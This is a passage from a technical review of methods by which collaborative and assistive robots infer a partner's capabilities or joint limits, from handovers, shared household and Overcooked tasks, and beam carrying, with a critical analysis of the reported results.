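In 1,600 simulated cases, the average error was between 0.05 and 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1, depending on the severities. The test was favourable because the simulated people moved exactly as the robot's behavioural model predicted. Even so, the robot finished early in only 27% of cases.

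The robot's estimates were worst for healthy elbows. In a physical test, one man acted out the impairments, using a harness for the elbow. The robot detected a fully restricted elbow by the second handover and finished after 11. When his elbow was free and his shoulder was also healthy or nearly so, its estimate for the elbow was about 0.4 too high. Since every estimate started at 0.5, the robot had learned very little. Semeraro and colleagues explain that a healthy shoulder brings the hand close to the mug by itself, so the elbow hardly has to bend and the robot never sees its full range, which is the problem of the unused action again. Choosing mug positions that require a deep bend would help, but the robot currently picks positions at random.

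### Real bodies and emulated impairments

None of the physical tests above included a person with an actual impairment, and results with simulated people can fail to hold even for real people without disabilities. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) put eight people without disabilities into virtual reality, where simulated robots tried to feed them, give them water, scratch an itch or wash an arm. The robots had trained on simulated people. The Jaco arm averaged 46% success with simulated people but only 16% with real ones. The other robot, a PR2, did about as well with real people (50%) as with simulated ones (46%), but neither robot completed the washing task with anyone.

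The simulated people had fixed heights and did not bend at the waist. After Erickson and colleagues varied height and waist bend and retrained the robots, success with real people rose to 37% for Jaco and 55% for the PR2, although washing still failed. The new policies scored about the same as the old ones in simulation, so testing there would not have revealed the problem. This is a reason to be cautious about Assistax, which bases its scratching, washing and arm-lifting tasks on the same simulator and simplifies the bodies to run faster.

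Restraining a real person avoids the errors of a simulated body. It also has an advantage over testing with patients, because the experimenters know which joint they have restricted and can compare the same person with and without the restriction. An occupational therapist who worked with Liu and colleagues confirmed that measurements taken with the bands on closely resembled the limitations of people who receive care. This is reasonable support for using bands to study which postures people can reach, but weaker support for claims about comfort or effort, because a band does not reproduce pain or fatigue, and a young adult pulling against it still has healthy muscles. Lagomarsino and Tassi plan to extend their work to people with real motor impairments.

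Emulation is least convincing as a test of a robot that has to infer a person's limits from their behaviour. A participant who has just put on a harness still reaches as they always have until the harness stops them. Someone who has lived with a stiff elbow for years may turn their trunk without thinking about it, or wait for the robot to come closer. Semeraro and colleagues tell people to keep still and use only the arm, which prevents them from turning their trunk but not from waiting. Learned non-use makes the limits even harder to infer, because the person does less than the arm can do. A robot that mistook this for a physical limit would require even less movement from the arm, and could add to the loss of function that Lagomarsino and Tassi want to prevent.

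## Inferring what a partner can do from shared household and kitchen tasks

A robot that shares the housework needs to know whether its partner can wash a plate, carry things into the bedroom or use a knife, while for a handover it may be enough to know how far the person's elbow bends. Tisnikar and colleagues developed a method called CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models) that learns what a partner can do from tasks the two do together. The robot observes how they divided the work in one task, looks for sets of abilities that would explain that division, and uses them to plan the next task.

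### Abilities as yes-or-no entries

CE-CM describes a partner by a list of ones and zeros. In TidyUP, a simulated household, the list has 20 entries, such as the ability to pick things up in the study. An action may require several abilities, and one ability may matter for many actions. If the partner lacks any ability that an action requires, the action changes nothing:

if any required entry is 0, next state = current state

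In Tisnikar and colleagues' model, a partner that tries to pick up a plate it cannot handle ends its turn with the plate still on the table. They could instead have removed impossible actions from the partner's options, but whether an action is possible can depend on the state. For example, a partner may be able to put a blanket down in the kitchen but not in the bedroom.

The entries are binary, so a partner always succeeds with the required abilities and always fails without them. In CHAIC, by contrast, the child sometimes got an object from above her normal reach. The helper also starts out knowing the goal, the rules of the domain, and the reward function, which includes any preferences about who does what. It observes the sequence of states the team passes through and has to infer only the partner's list of abilities.

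### The simulate-and-compare loop

An exact Bayesian update would require the probability of the observed behaviour under every possible list. With 20 entries there are 2²⁰ lists, or about a million, and each one poses its own planning problem. CE-CM uses approximate Bayesian computation, which replaces the probability calculation with simulation. After each task, the helper goes through these steps:

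1. Draw a list at random from the prior.
2. Plan the task for both agents as if the partner had exactly those abilities, and record the states that would follow.
3. Keep the list if the simulated states are close enough to the observed ones.
4. Repeat this for 500 draws in all, and add the lists it keeps to those from earlier tasks.
5. For each ability, calculate the share of all these lists that include it, and set the entry to 1 if the share is above 0.5.
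6. Plan the next task for both agents with the resulting list, but carry out only its own part.

In TidyUP, the helper measures how close the two records are by Jaccard distance. It takes all the facts that hold in either record, such as the bowl being in the kitchen at a certain step, and calculates the fraction that hold in only one. It keeps the list if this fraction is below 0.24.

Suppose there are only three abilities: washing dishes, putting things down in the bedroom and putting things down in the bathroom. The partner has the first and last, so its true list is (1, 0, 1). A joint plan scores 1 for each job the partner does and 2 for each job the helper does, and lower scores are better, so the best plan gives the partner every job it can do. As in TidyUP, the prior probability that the partner has each ability is 80%. For simplicity, the helper keeps only lists that predict the observed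 behaviour exactly.

The first task is to wash a bowl and take a blanket to the bedroom. The partner washes the bowl and the helper ends up with the blanket. Only lists that include washing and exclude the bedroom predict this, and about 80 of the 500 draws fit (500 × 0.8 × 0.2). About 64 of those 80 also include the bathroom, so the shares for washing, bedroom and bathroom are 100%, 0% and 80%, and the estimate is (1, 0, 1). The estimate is correct, but its bathroom entry comes entirely from the prior because neither job involved the bathroom.

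In the second task, the partner takes a toothbrush to the bathroom. About 400 sampled lists include the bathroom and predict this, and 320 of them also include the bedroom, which the task did not test. The helper now has 480 lists, and 67% of them include the bedroom, so the bedroom entry changes from 0 to 1. The helper will therefore leave the next blanket to the partner, which cannot put it away.

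An exact Bayesian update would avoid this mistake because it multiplies the evidence from different tasks, so the bedroom would stay at 0%. The published CE-CM algorithm draws new lists from the same prior after every task and pools the lists it keeps, so uninformative tasks dilute informative ones. This dilution is most harmful when the prior strongly favours an ability that few tasks test. TidyUP's goals specify a room for all four objects in the home, which probably limits the harm. In the kitchen experiments, the helper draws all lists with equal probability, so an uninformative task moves a share towards 50% but should not move it past 50%.

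One advantage of pooling is that no single task can permanently rule out a list. In one kitchen test, Tisnikar and colleagues replaced a partner that could not cut or deliver food with one that could not handle plates or deliver food. The helper's estimate recovered until only about one entry in ten was wrong. Neither partner could deliver food, so part of the old list was still correct.

The loop comes from CAMO (Capability Modelling from Observations), which Tisnikar, Canal and Leonetti published in 2024. CAMO estimates continuous physical quantities, such as joint limits, and its observer does not take part in the task. By default, the code in Sensible-Robots' *learning-joint-limits* takes 2,000 samples per task for a simulated robot arm and 5,000 in a scenario with a person and a robot. No sample is likely to match a continuous limit exactly, so the code smooths the accepted samples into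 a probability curve. CE-CM replaces the continuous limits with yes-or-no entries and makes the observer a teammate that must act on its estimate.

### Dividing the housework in TidyUP

TidyUP has five rooms and four objects: a plate, a bowl, a toothbrush and a blanket. The agents have to clean the objects and put each one in its designated room. The helper can do everything. The high-capability partner can do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. The low-capability partner can go anywhere but can handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom.

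The costs make the preferred division of labour fairly clear. A job with the plate or bowl costs 1 for the partner and 4 for the helper, a job with the toothbrush costs 1 and 2, and a job with the blanket costs 1 for either. If the partner leaves a plate to the helper, the job costs much more than if the partner had done it, which is good evidence that the partner could not. Leaving the blanket is weaker evidence because the cost is the same either way. Chou and colleagues' inferences about closed cells rest on the same principle.

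Tisnikar and colleagues ran 20 sequences of five tasks and measured the fraction of wrong entries in the estimated list of the partner's abilities (the normalised Hamming distance). With both partners, CE-CM's error fell close to zero within five tasks. The team also tested two simpler helpers. The optimistic one always assumes full ability, so its error never changed. The pessimistic one adds an ability to its list only after seeing the partner use it, and it learned more slowly than CE-CM.

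The helper can succeed without ever drawing the partner's true list of abilities, because lists that are wrong about different abilities can still produce a correct majority for each entry. With the 80% prior, the helper would draw the high-capability partner's exact list about once every three tasks and almost never draw the low-capability partner's.

The high-capability partner lacks only two of the 20 abilities, so assuming full ability would already give an error of 0.10. This makes near-zero error less impressive for this partner. Four of the 20 abilities also involve washing objects outside the kitchen, which nobody in TidyUP can do. No behaviour could reveal those abilities, so the helper's estimates of them depend on the prior. The improvement still matters in practice because the two missing abilities determine who can finish a job in the bedroom or living room.

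The partner can overrule the helper when their plans conflict. At first, the partner corrected about 75% of actions. After five tasks, the correction rate had fallen below 30% with the high-capability partner and below 5% with the low-capability one. The helper therefore coordinated better with the less able partner, probably because there are fewer ways to share the work with that partner.

Some of the remaining corrections concern only timing. If both plans have the partner wash the bowl but one schedules it two steps later, the mismatch can count as a correction. To allow for this, Tisnikar and colleagues also measured how much the two plans agreed on who does what, dividing the assignments they shared by all the assignments in either plan. The overlap exceeded 75% with the high-capability partner and 95% with the low-capability one, higher than with either simpler helper. The experiment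 did not include an oracle with the true list, which would have shown how many corrections remain when the helper has nothing to infer.

### Fewer impossible assignments in Overcooked

The second domain is a version of Overcooked in which agents choose whole actions, such as fetching a tomato or chopping, and a path-finding program handles the individual steps. There are nine tasks, one for each combination of three kitchen layouts and three recipes. The helper learns from five of them, and Tisnikar and colleagues test its plans on the other four. The list has ten entries: one for each of three vegetables, two plates and two knives, and one each for chopping, delivering and moving out of the way.

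CE-CM was tested with three simulated partners: one that could not handle vegetables, one that could not cut or deliver, and one that could not handle plates or deliver. After five tasks, its error was between 0.18 and 0.20 for all three. The partner that could not handle vegetables lacked three of the ten abilities, so a helper that assumed the partner could do everything would have an error of 0.30. CE-CM got about two abilities wrong instead of three, even though none of the 500 ability lists it sampled matched that partner's true list.

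Using these estimates, the helper assigned its partners far fewer impossible actions, and on the four new tasks a higher proportion of its planned actions were feasible than of the optimistic helper's. This is direct evidence that a list learned on some tasks can be useful on others. However, the evidence covers only plans made in advance for the whole task, and the measurements did not include how many dishes the teams delivered or how quickly.

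The comparison is also not fully controlled, because the two helpers choose actions differently. CE-CM plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and focuses on the promising ones. The optimistic helper follows a policy learned through 70 million steps of training with a fully capable partner. Tisnikar and colleagues argue that a fully trained policy of this kind behaves much like the planner. But CE-CM's planner also has a function that removes infeasible actions, so the gap may not come entirely from what the helper learned about its partner.

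The share of corrected actions, where lower is better, hardly changed when the helper worked with the partner that could not handle vegetables or the one that could not cut or deliver, and it fell only modestly with the third.

### Why a partner's limits don't determine its plan

Suppose the recipe needs lettuce and onion, and both agents can fetch and chop either. In one plan the helper takes the lettuce and the partner takes the onion, and in another they swap. The team in Overcooked loses 0.1 points per step, gains 0.5 for a correct chop and 1 for the right dish, and loses 1 for a wrong dish. None of these rewards depends on who does the work, so the two plans earn the same score if they take equally long.

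A helper that knows its partner's list perfectly still has to guess which plan the partner has in mind. If each chooses at random between two plans, they disagree half the time, and the partner has to correct the helper. With three independent choices like this, they agree on all three only one time in eight. This is a kitchen version of Hu and colleagues' identical-levers problem.

A limit can remove the ambiguity. If the partner cannot handle onions, the only possible plan is for the helper to take the onion. A limit that affects neither plan doesn't help. In TidyUP, the costs removed much of the ambiguity by making one agent the obvious choice for the plate and bowl, which is probably why corrections fell in TidyUP but not in Overcooked.

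The correction rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a helper knows its partner's limits. The share of assignments the partner cannot do is more relevant, and these errors have worse consequences. If a partner unexpectedly fetches the lettuce, the helper can fetch the onion instead, but if the helper waits for chopped onion from someone who cannot use a knife, the dish may never be finished. Tisnikar and colleagues propose modelling preferences alongside capabilities, which could also reduce the harmless disagreements.

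The ambiguity also interferes with the inference. CE-CM simulates one joint plan for each list and compares it with what happened. If the partner chose another equally good plan, the helper may reject the partner's true list.

### Comparing each list with many plans

CE-CM-Div addresses this by producing up to 50 different plans for each candidate list. The helper keeps the list if at least one of them comes close enough to the observed behaviour:

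smallest distance between any simulated plan and the observed one ≤ threshold

The planner takes these plans from its search tree and discards those that visit mostly the same states as others. This filter can leave the set full of near-duplicates if it is too lenient, or remove useful plans if it is too strict. Tisnikar and colleagues found that a moderate setting gave the most accurate estimates.

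The rule also has a drawback, because it ignores how much more probable the observed behaviour is under one list than under another. For example, a fully capable partner might be able to follow any of 50 plans, five of which leave all the tomatoes to the helper, while a partner that cannot handle tomatoes could follow only those five. If partners choose evenly among their plans and the helper observes one of the five, that plan has a probability of 1/5 under the restricted list and 1/50 under the full one, so the observation favours the restricted list by ten to one. CE-CM-Div keeps both lists because each has a matching plan. This avoids rejecting the true list, but discards much of the evidence from what the partner left undone.

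### Fifteen people with restricted controls

To test this with people, Tisnikar and colleagues recruited 15 participants with a mean age of 28. Each played 15 episodes of Overcooked, five under each of the three sets of restrictions, producing 225 recorded trajectories. The restrictions applied to the game's controls, so no one had to have or imitate a physical impairment. The screen listed the forbidden actions, so participants knew their limits from the start, unlike someone who has just put on a harness and must discover how it restricts them.

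Participants worked with an assistant named Robbie, which followed a fixed policy trained with fully capable agents. The screen showed Robbie's next planned action, and participants could tell Robbie to do something else.

People often played differently from the planner, even when the planner had the same restrictions. How much they differed from one another depended on the task. In one kitchen, all participants used the same strategy for a lettuce-and-onion dish, but their play varied much more when tomato was added. CE-CM typically kept fewer than ten lists per task, seldom found a match, and frequently failed to update its estimate. CE-CM-Div kept 120 to 175 lists over five tasks.

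Keeping more lists is useful only if they are accurate, and the estimates did improve. The table gives the fraction of wrong entries. The values in the column for assuming full ability follow directly from the number of abilities missing from each list.

| What the person could not do | Assuming full ability | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.20–0.40 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
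| Handle plates or deliver | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The middle row has a range because it is unclear how the experimenters encoded "cut". The person lacks two abilities, including delivery, if "cut" means only the ability to chop, and four if it also covers both knives.

CE-CM-Div clearly beat CE-CM, but by this measure it was hardly better than assuming that everyone can do everything. A difference of 0.01 or 0.03 is less than a third of one entry in a ten-entry list. With the person who could not cut or deliver, CE-CM-Div may even have done worse than that assumption. CE-CM did worse than the assumption in every row, and its score of 0.75 is worse than the 0.5 that coin tosses would average.

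The scores could still hide an advantage, because they count all errors equally. If a person lacks three abilities, a helper that assumes full ability gets three entries wrong and misses every limit. CE-CM-Div would also get three wrong if it identified two of those limits but wrongly ruled out two abilities the person had. It would, however, know about most of the person's limits. Whether that is better depends on how bad it is to assign an impossible job compared with taking over a job the person could have done. Separate counts of missed limits and false alarms would show whether CE-CM-Div misses fewer limits, but Tisnikar and colleagues report only the combined error for the human data.

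### When the partner does not know or does not correct

CE-CM assumes that the partner knows what both agents can do. The helper needs this assumption to interpret how the two divide the work. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot is good with fragile dishes might leave it a bowl they could easily have washed, and CE-CM would take this as evidence that they cannot wash bowls. The simulated partners always knew both agents' abilities, and they planned with the same kind of joint planner that the helper used to interpret them. A visitor meeting a household robot for the first time would not know its abilities and would not plan this way.

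*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) studies a person and a robot who don't know each other's capabilities. Non-expert users may not know what the robot can physically do, and the robot has to learn both the person's goal and their abilities. In a simulated shopping task, the robot starts by assuming that the person is fully capable and learns about them over five rounds, with a new goal each round but the same abilities. According to the paper, the robot learned the abilities quickly and earned more reward over the long run than a planner that inferred only goals. That planner also lacked a second component of the method, so the capability model may not account for all of the gain. Ye and colleagues say the method represents a capability as the probability that an action succeeds, which would suit a person who can lift a heavy pan only some of the time.

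CE-CM's other major assumption is that the partner corrects the helper whenever their plans conflict. Suppose the helper wrongly expects its partner to take a blanket to the bedroom, and the partner says nothing, so the helper waits while the blanket stays where it is. This delay should be strong evidence of a limit, but it may not match any simulated plan, because a planner that knows the partner's list has no reason to assign an action that will have no effect. The helper could then reject every list and learn nothing from its mistake. CHAIC's helper, by contrast, gets its best evidence from failed attempts.

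Corrections were easy in the human study because Robbie displayed its next action and the participant could change it by pressing a key. Corrections were also optional, and when a participant let Robbie do something slightly inefficient, the trajectory no longer followed the participant's preferred plan, although CE-CM assumes that it does. In a home, a person would have to notice what the robot was about to do and stop it in time.

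Tisnikar and colleagues also analysed the human recordings only after the games were over. Robbie never used a capability estimate, so the study measures how well the method interprets people's behaviour, not whether it would have helped them. This matters because a helper that acts on its estimates changes the evidence it sees next. If it wrongly decides that someone cannot chop, it may start doing all the chopping itself. If the person lets it carry on instead of correcting it, the next trajectory will seem to confirm the error.

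Some of the same researchers had earlier estimated abilities during the interaction. In *Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction* (2023), Sun, Cohn and Leonetti have the robot adjust its behaviour by reinforcement learning and treat the actions that enter its improved policy as evidence of what the person can do. *LASR 2024 Team Description Paper* (Leonetti, Canal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the designer first specifies which human ability each robot action depends on. Moving fast, for example, requires a person who can walk fast. If the robot collects enough evidence that the person lacks the ability, it disables the action and finds another way to do the task. The researchers demonstrated this on several tasks, including one with a real TIAGo robot. Orkwis, Dimitropoulou and Bhattacharjee also have a robot actively infer, from a small number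 of interactions, which arm postures a person can reach.

CE-CM becomes computationally demanding as the problem grows, because the helper needs a joint plan for every list it draws, and the computation required for joint planning rises exponentially with the number of agents. CE-CM-Div requires even more because it finds many plans for each list. A designer also has to name the abilities in advance, and entries such as "can handle plates" cannot describe an arm that moves a plate easily from one posture but not at all from another. Ye and colleagues adapted CE-CM-Div to estimate joint limits as a baseline for beam carrying, and it was less accurate than their own method.

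## Inferring a robot's joint limits from watching it carry a beam

A robot helping a partner carry a beam needs to know how far and how fast each of the partner's joints can turn, and a list of kitchen skills is too coarse to capture this. In Ye and colleagues' method, the helper watches a demonstrator and the constrained partner carry an object together and estimates the partner's joint limits from the actions of both.

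The helper knows the goal of each demonstration and how the object responds to the robots' actions. It observes the full state and every action either robot takes. It has a finite list of candidate limits and must work out which one best explains what it saw.

### Three carrying tasks

In the simplest setting, two agents push on opposite ends of a rigid rod in a two-dimensional world. Every push has the same strength and goes in one of 64 directions. The demonstrator can push in any of them, but the partner can push only within a certain range of angles. Of the 2,665 candidate ranges, the tests use three, which are 30°, 45° and 65° wide and have the same centre.

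The second setting has two UR5e arms, industrial robots with six joints, fixed in place and holding the ends of a beam. At each step, both arms choose one of 257 velocities for the beam, and the simulator combines the two choices into a single motion. Each of the partner's joints may have a reduced top speed, a tighter lower position limit or a tighter upper one, which makes 18 possible restrictions. The 172 candidates are one arm with no restriction, 18 with one and 153 with two. In one test the partner's first joint is slow, in another its third joint has a tighter lower limit, and in the last it has both restrictions.

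The same joint limit can prevent a beam motion from one posture and allow it from another, so the helper has to work out which motions each candidate limit would allow from the arm's current posture.

In the third setting, the arms stand on mobile bases, and each robot chooses among 1,281 motions. The partner may have a limit on the directions its base can move as well as one on its arm. Ye and colleagues combine 25 possibilities for the base with 19 for the arm, which gives 475 candidates.

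The demonstrations take place without obstacles and require a range of motions. Within each setting, the tasks are the same whatever limit the partner has, so the helper cannot infer the limit from the choice of tasks.

### How compensation hides a limit and also reveals it

Suppose the partner's first joint is slow and the two arms have to sweep the beam to the left. Sweeping at full speed would jam the beam, so the demonstrator slows down to match its partner. The beam arrives on course, and an observer who watched only the beam would see nothing wrong, except perhaps that it moved slowly. The partner's own movement is also weak evidence of a slow joint, because a healthy arm would turn slowly too if the other end of the beam was moving slowly.

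The demonstrator's movement can be much better evidence. The demonstrator is healthy and can move fast, and a fast sweep would have been better for the task if the partner could have kept up. The demonstrator's decision to slow down is therefore hard to explain unless the partner has a limit. An unused action is informative when using it would have improved the result, and here that action is the demonstrator's fast sweep.

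People compensate in a similar way. In an experiment from *Dyadic movement synchronization while performing incongruent trajectories requires mutual adaptation*, an obstacle forced one member of a pair to take a longer path. The two still moved in time with each other because one or both adapted, which for the person on the longer path meant moving faster. An observer who recorded only when each movement ended could have missed the obstacle.

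### Predicting the actions of both robots

To use the demonstrator's behaviour as evidence, the helper has to predict how it would act beside a partner with each candidate limit. Ye and colleagues' behavioural model gives every pair of actions a value, which measures how good the pair is for the carrying task. Each robot then tends to choose actions with a high value, but not always the best one:

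probability of an action ∝ exp(average value of the action / temperature)

The average is over the other robot's likely actions. The temperature sets how consistently a robot picks the better action. If one action is worth 0.5 more than another, the robot is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it at a temperature of 0.5, and about 148 times as likely at a temperature of 0.1. An action the partner could not perform under the candidate limit gets a probability of zero.

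Each robot's probabilities depend on the other's, so the calculation updates them in turn. It starts with both robots choosing at random among the actions open to them, updates the demonstrator's probabilities, uses those to update the partner's, and repeats. To keep the process stable, each update moves the probabilities only halfway, on a logarithmic scale, to their newly calculated values. The result is a pair of mutual soft responses, meaning that each robot responds to the other and neither always chooses the best action.

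Suppose, as an invented example, that each robot can sweep either fast or slowly. The outcome is worth 1 if both sweep fast, 0.5 if both sweep slowly and 0 if they differ, and the temperature is 0.25. With a healthy partner, the calculation converges to a probability of about 98% that each robot sweeps fast. If the partner's joint is too slow for the fast sweep, a fast sweep by the demonstrator is worth 0 and a slow one is worth 0.5. The demonstrator then sweeps slowly with a probability of 88%, compared with 2% beside a healthy partner. The partner's limit therefore changes the prediction for both robots.

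### From observed actions to a belief

In that example, the partner's slow sweep alone would reveal the fault, because a healthy partner would almost never choose it. On many steps, the partner's action is weaker evidence. Suppose that at some point in the task, a healthy partner would move gently 80% of the time and a limited one always would. A gentle movement is then 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely from a limited partner as from a healthy one. Suppose also that the demonstrator would swing wide 80% of the time beside a limited partner and 30% of the time beside a healthy one. A wide swing is then 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67 times as likely beside a limited partner as beside a healthy one.

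The helper multiplies these factors. The table shows how strongly the helper believes the partner is limited, assuming it starts from even odds and makes the same observation at each step.

| Evidence | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's action only | 56% | 61% |
| Both robots' actions | 77% | 92% |

With the partner's actions alone, the helper would need 11 such steps to reach 92%.

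Ye and colleagues' method does the same for hundreds or thousands of candidates. The capability score of a candidate is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the observed actions of both robots:

score = log(product over all steps of the probability of the demonstrator's action × the probability of the partner's action)

belief in a candidate ∝ prior probability × exp(score)

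The helper doesn't know how consistently the two robots choose good actions. A single poor movement could rule out the true limit if the helper assumed that they nearly always choose the best action, but it would learn nothing from their actions if it assumed that they were very inconsistent. In the rod setting, the method tries seven temperatures for each agent, from 0.001 to 0.1, and calculates the probability of the observed actions under all 49 combinations. It then averages these probabilities, weighted by each combination's prior probability, and takes the logarithm of the result. It also mixes each agent's predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution, weighted at 2%, so that one unusual push cannot eliminate a plausible candidate.

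### Where neural networks replace the exact calculation

Scoring every candidate exactly requires computing the mutual responses for each one at every observed state. In the rod setting, each agent has 64 directions, so each computation covers 4,096 pairs of actions. In the mobile setting, each robot has 1,281 motions, which gives about 1.6 million pairs. The eight demonstrations for each mobile test contain 100 steps in total, so the helper would have to repeat the computation 47,500 times to compare all 475 candidates.

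Ye and colleagues instead train neural networks in advance on simulated teams with known limits. The networks do more of the calculation in more complex settings.

For the rod, a network estimates only the value of each direction to each agent, given the state and a candidate limit. It learned from 98,304 examples computed with the behavioural model. The method turns these values into probabilities, then calculates the score with the formula.

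For the fixed arms, the network estimates directly, rather than through probabilities, how much each step should add to a candidate's score. Its inputs are the state, the two actions, the resulting motion and the candidate. The method sums these estimates over the demonstrations.

For the mobile robots, a recurrent network processes a whole demonstration before scoring it. The network scores the arm limit and the base limit separately, and the method combines the two scores. Scoring them separately probably matters a great deal, because the network trained on teams with only 25 combinations of limits. Another three combinations were used for validation.

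In both arm settings, a separate check removes any candidate that the observed motion contradicts, such as one that allows less speed in the first joint than the partner showed. The check cannot establish a limit, because an unrestricted arm could have made every motion that a restricted arm made, so the evidence for a limit has to come from the scores.

The learned scores are approximations, so when the helper is 90% confident in an arm setting, it may not be right nine times in ten. Ye and colleagues measure how close the final estimates are to the truth, but do not report whether the confidence levels are reliable.

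### How accurate the estimates were

Ye and colleagues gave the helper one, two, four or eight demonstrations and measured its error as the normalised Hamming distance between the estimated and true limits, which is the fraction of entries that differ. For the rod, the entries show whether the partner can push in each of 72 directions. For the fixed arms, they show which of 18 possible restrictions apply. For the mobile robots, the error is the average of the base and arm errors.

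They compared the method with their adaptation of Tisnikar and colleagues' CE-CM-Div for these tasks, and with a version of the method retrained on the partner's behaviour alone. Each figure is an average over three random seeds.

| Setting and method | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod: CE-CM-Div | 0.304 | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.302 |
| Rod: partner only | 0.104 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
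| Rod: both agents | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Fixed arms: CE-CM-Div | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Fixed arms: partner only | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Fixed arms: both robots | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Mobile arms: CE-CM-Div | 0.306 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Mobile arms: partner only | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.042 |
| Mobile arms: both robots | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.009 |

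With the rod, using the demonstrator's behaviour helps only when the helper has seen few demonstrations. It reduces the number of wrong directions from about seven in 72 to about four after one demonstration, and from about two to almost none after two. After four, the versions with and without it tie, and after eight, the version that ignores the demonstrator is marginally better. That last difference is not meaningful, because the remaining error of 0.002 corresponds to a single wrong direction across all three test cases and three seeds. The rod's limit applies directly to the pushes the helper observes, and a few varied demonstrations are apparently enough for those pushes to reveal the whole range.

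Poor estimates can also get low errors on this measure. The partner's true range covers only 30° to 65° of a full circle, so an estimate that ruled out every direction would have an average error of 0.13. CE-CM-Div did considerably worse than that, and the partner-only version did only slightly better after one demonstration.

With the fixed arms, the demonstrator's behaviour helped at every number of demonstrations and roughly halved the error. The absolute numbers are small, since the three test cases have 18 entries each, or 54 in total. An error of 0.019 is therefore about one wrong entry, and 0.037 is two. Watching both robots reduced the error by between one and two entries. After eight demonstrations, the error also averages one entry, but its standard error is 0.011, which is what three seeds with zero, one and two wrong entries would produce.

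The three test cases contain only four real limits (one, one and two). If the wrong entry was a missed limit rather than a false alarm, the helper failed to detect a quarter of them.

An estimator that always answered "no restriction" would miss the four real limits and get everything else right, for an error of 4/54, or 0.074. CE-CM-Div also scored 0.074 every time, so it was no more accurate than an estimator that made no observations. It may not have always answered "no restriction", because other combinations of missed limits and false alarms also add up to four errors.

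The comparison with CE-CM-Div is not entirely fair, as Ye and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that directly comparable baselines are scarce. CE-CM-Div compares sequences of states without using the robots' recorded actions, and it was designed for lists of household and kitchen skills. The partner-only version is a better baseline for measuring what the demonstrator's behaviour adds. It beat CE-CM-Div in every column, and in the rod and mobile settings, most of the improvement over CE-CM-Div did not require the demonstrator's behaviour.

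In the mobile setting, watching both robots gave a lower average error in every comparison. But with one or two demonstrations, the differences of 0.011 and 0.018 are much smaller than the standard error of 0.060. The advantage is clear only with more demonstrations, especially with eight, where watching both robots lowered the error from 0.042 to 0.009.

More demonstrations matter here partly because Ye and colleagues had most of them exercise either the arms or the bases. Six of the eight mainly exercise the arms while the bases stand still, and two mainly exercise the bases while the arms hold their posture. A demonstration with stationary bases is poor evidence about where the partner's base can go, so a single demonstration leaves the estimate for either the arm or the base close to guesswork.

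### How earlier methods inferred constraints

The partner's factor of 1.25 in the example above comes from a rule that Scobee and Sastry derive in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a constraint rules out behaviour that an unconstrained agent would show 20% of the time, everything else the agent might do becomes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as likely. The best single explanation is therefore the constraint that rules out the largest share of an unconstrained agent's expected behaviour without ruling out anything observed.

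By this rule, the absence of an action is not evidence of a constraint if nobody would choose that action anyway. In one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, an agent crossed a 9×9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and one of the true constraints forbade diagonal moves up and to the left. The algorithm found other constraints but missed this one, because an agent heading right would hardly ever move that way.

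The rule also needs some limit on adding constraints. Otherwise, the most likely explanation would always forbid everything the agent had not done. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the same trade-off as a penalty on the size of the constraint set. In the fixed-arm setting, the counterpart in Ye and colleagues' method is a prior that favours candidates with fewer restrictions.

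False alarms occur even with such a safeguard. Scobee and Sastry applied their algorithm to other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. It detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it also marked three open cells as closed. In their simulated grid, false alarms became rarer with more demonstrations.

Most of this earlier work is about finding constraints in the surroundings, such as closed cells. Chou and colleagues' method would not transfer directly to the beam, because it uses the performer's known physical limits to work out which more efficient paths the performer could have followed. In the beam setting, the helper knows the surroundings and has to infer those limits.

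Chou and colleagues also prove that an observer can be sure a point is closed only if it lies near the edge of the closed region. If a walker moves at most 10 centimetres per step, for example, the point must be within 10 centimetres of the edge. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem because their candidates are joint limits. If a joint's upper limit is 90°, every angle beyond 90° is also out of reach, so the observer only needs to find the limit.

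Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) extend constraint inference to several agents at once in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*. They infer rules that hold between agents, such as how far apart two robots must stay or whether one must keep the other in sight. Their method assumes that no agent could do better by slightly changing its own path while the others kept to theirs. When they applied a method designed for single agents to the same kind of problem, it failed to recover the constraints accurately. This fits the results with the fixed arms, although they infer shared rules, not the physical limits of one partner.

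Some constraints are provably impossible to learn from demonstrations. If other constraints prevent the agents from ever reaching a limit, their behaviour doesn't depend on exactly where that limit is. Suppose a low shelf stops the pair from raising the beam far enough to bend the partner's elbow past 90°. The helper can't learn from demonstrations under that shelf whether the elbow would stop at 100° or 140°, but it doesn't need to know unless someone moves the shelf.

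### Choosing more informative demonstrations

The error with the fixed arms stayed at 0.019 as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. The eight demonstrations cover only six different beam motions, so some are repeats. If none of the six motions reaches the joint limit in question, repeating them will not reveal it. The learned scores could also be causing the error, in which case better demonstrations might not help.

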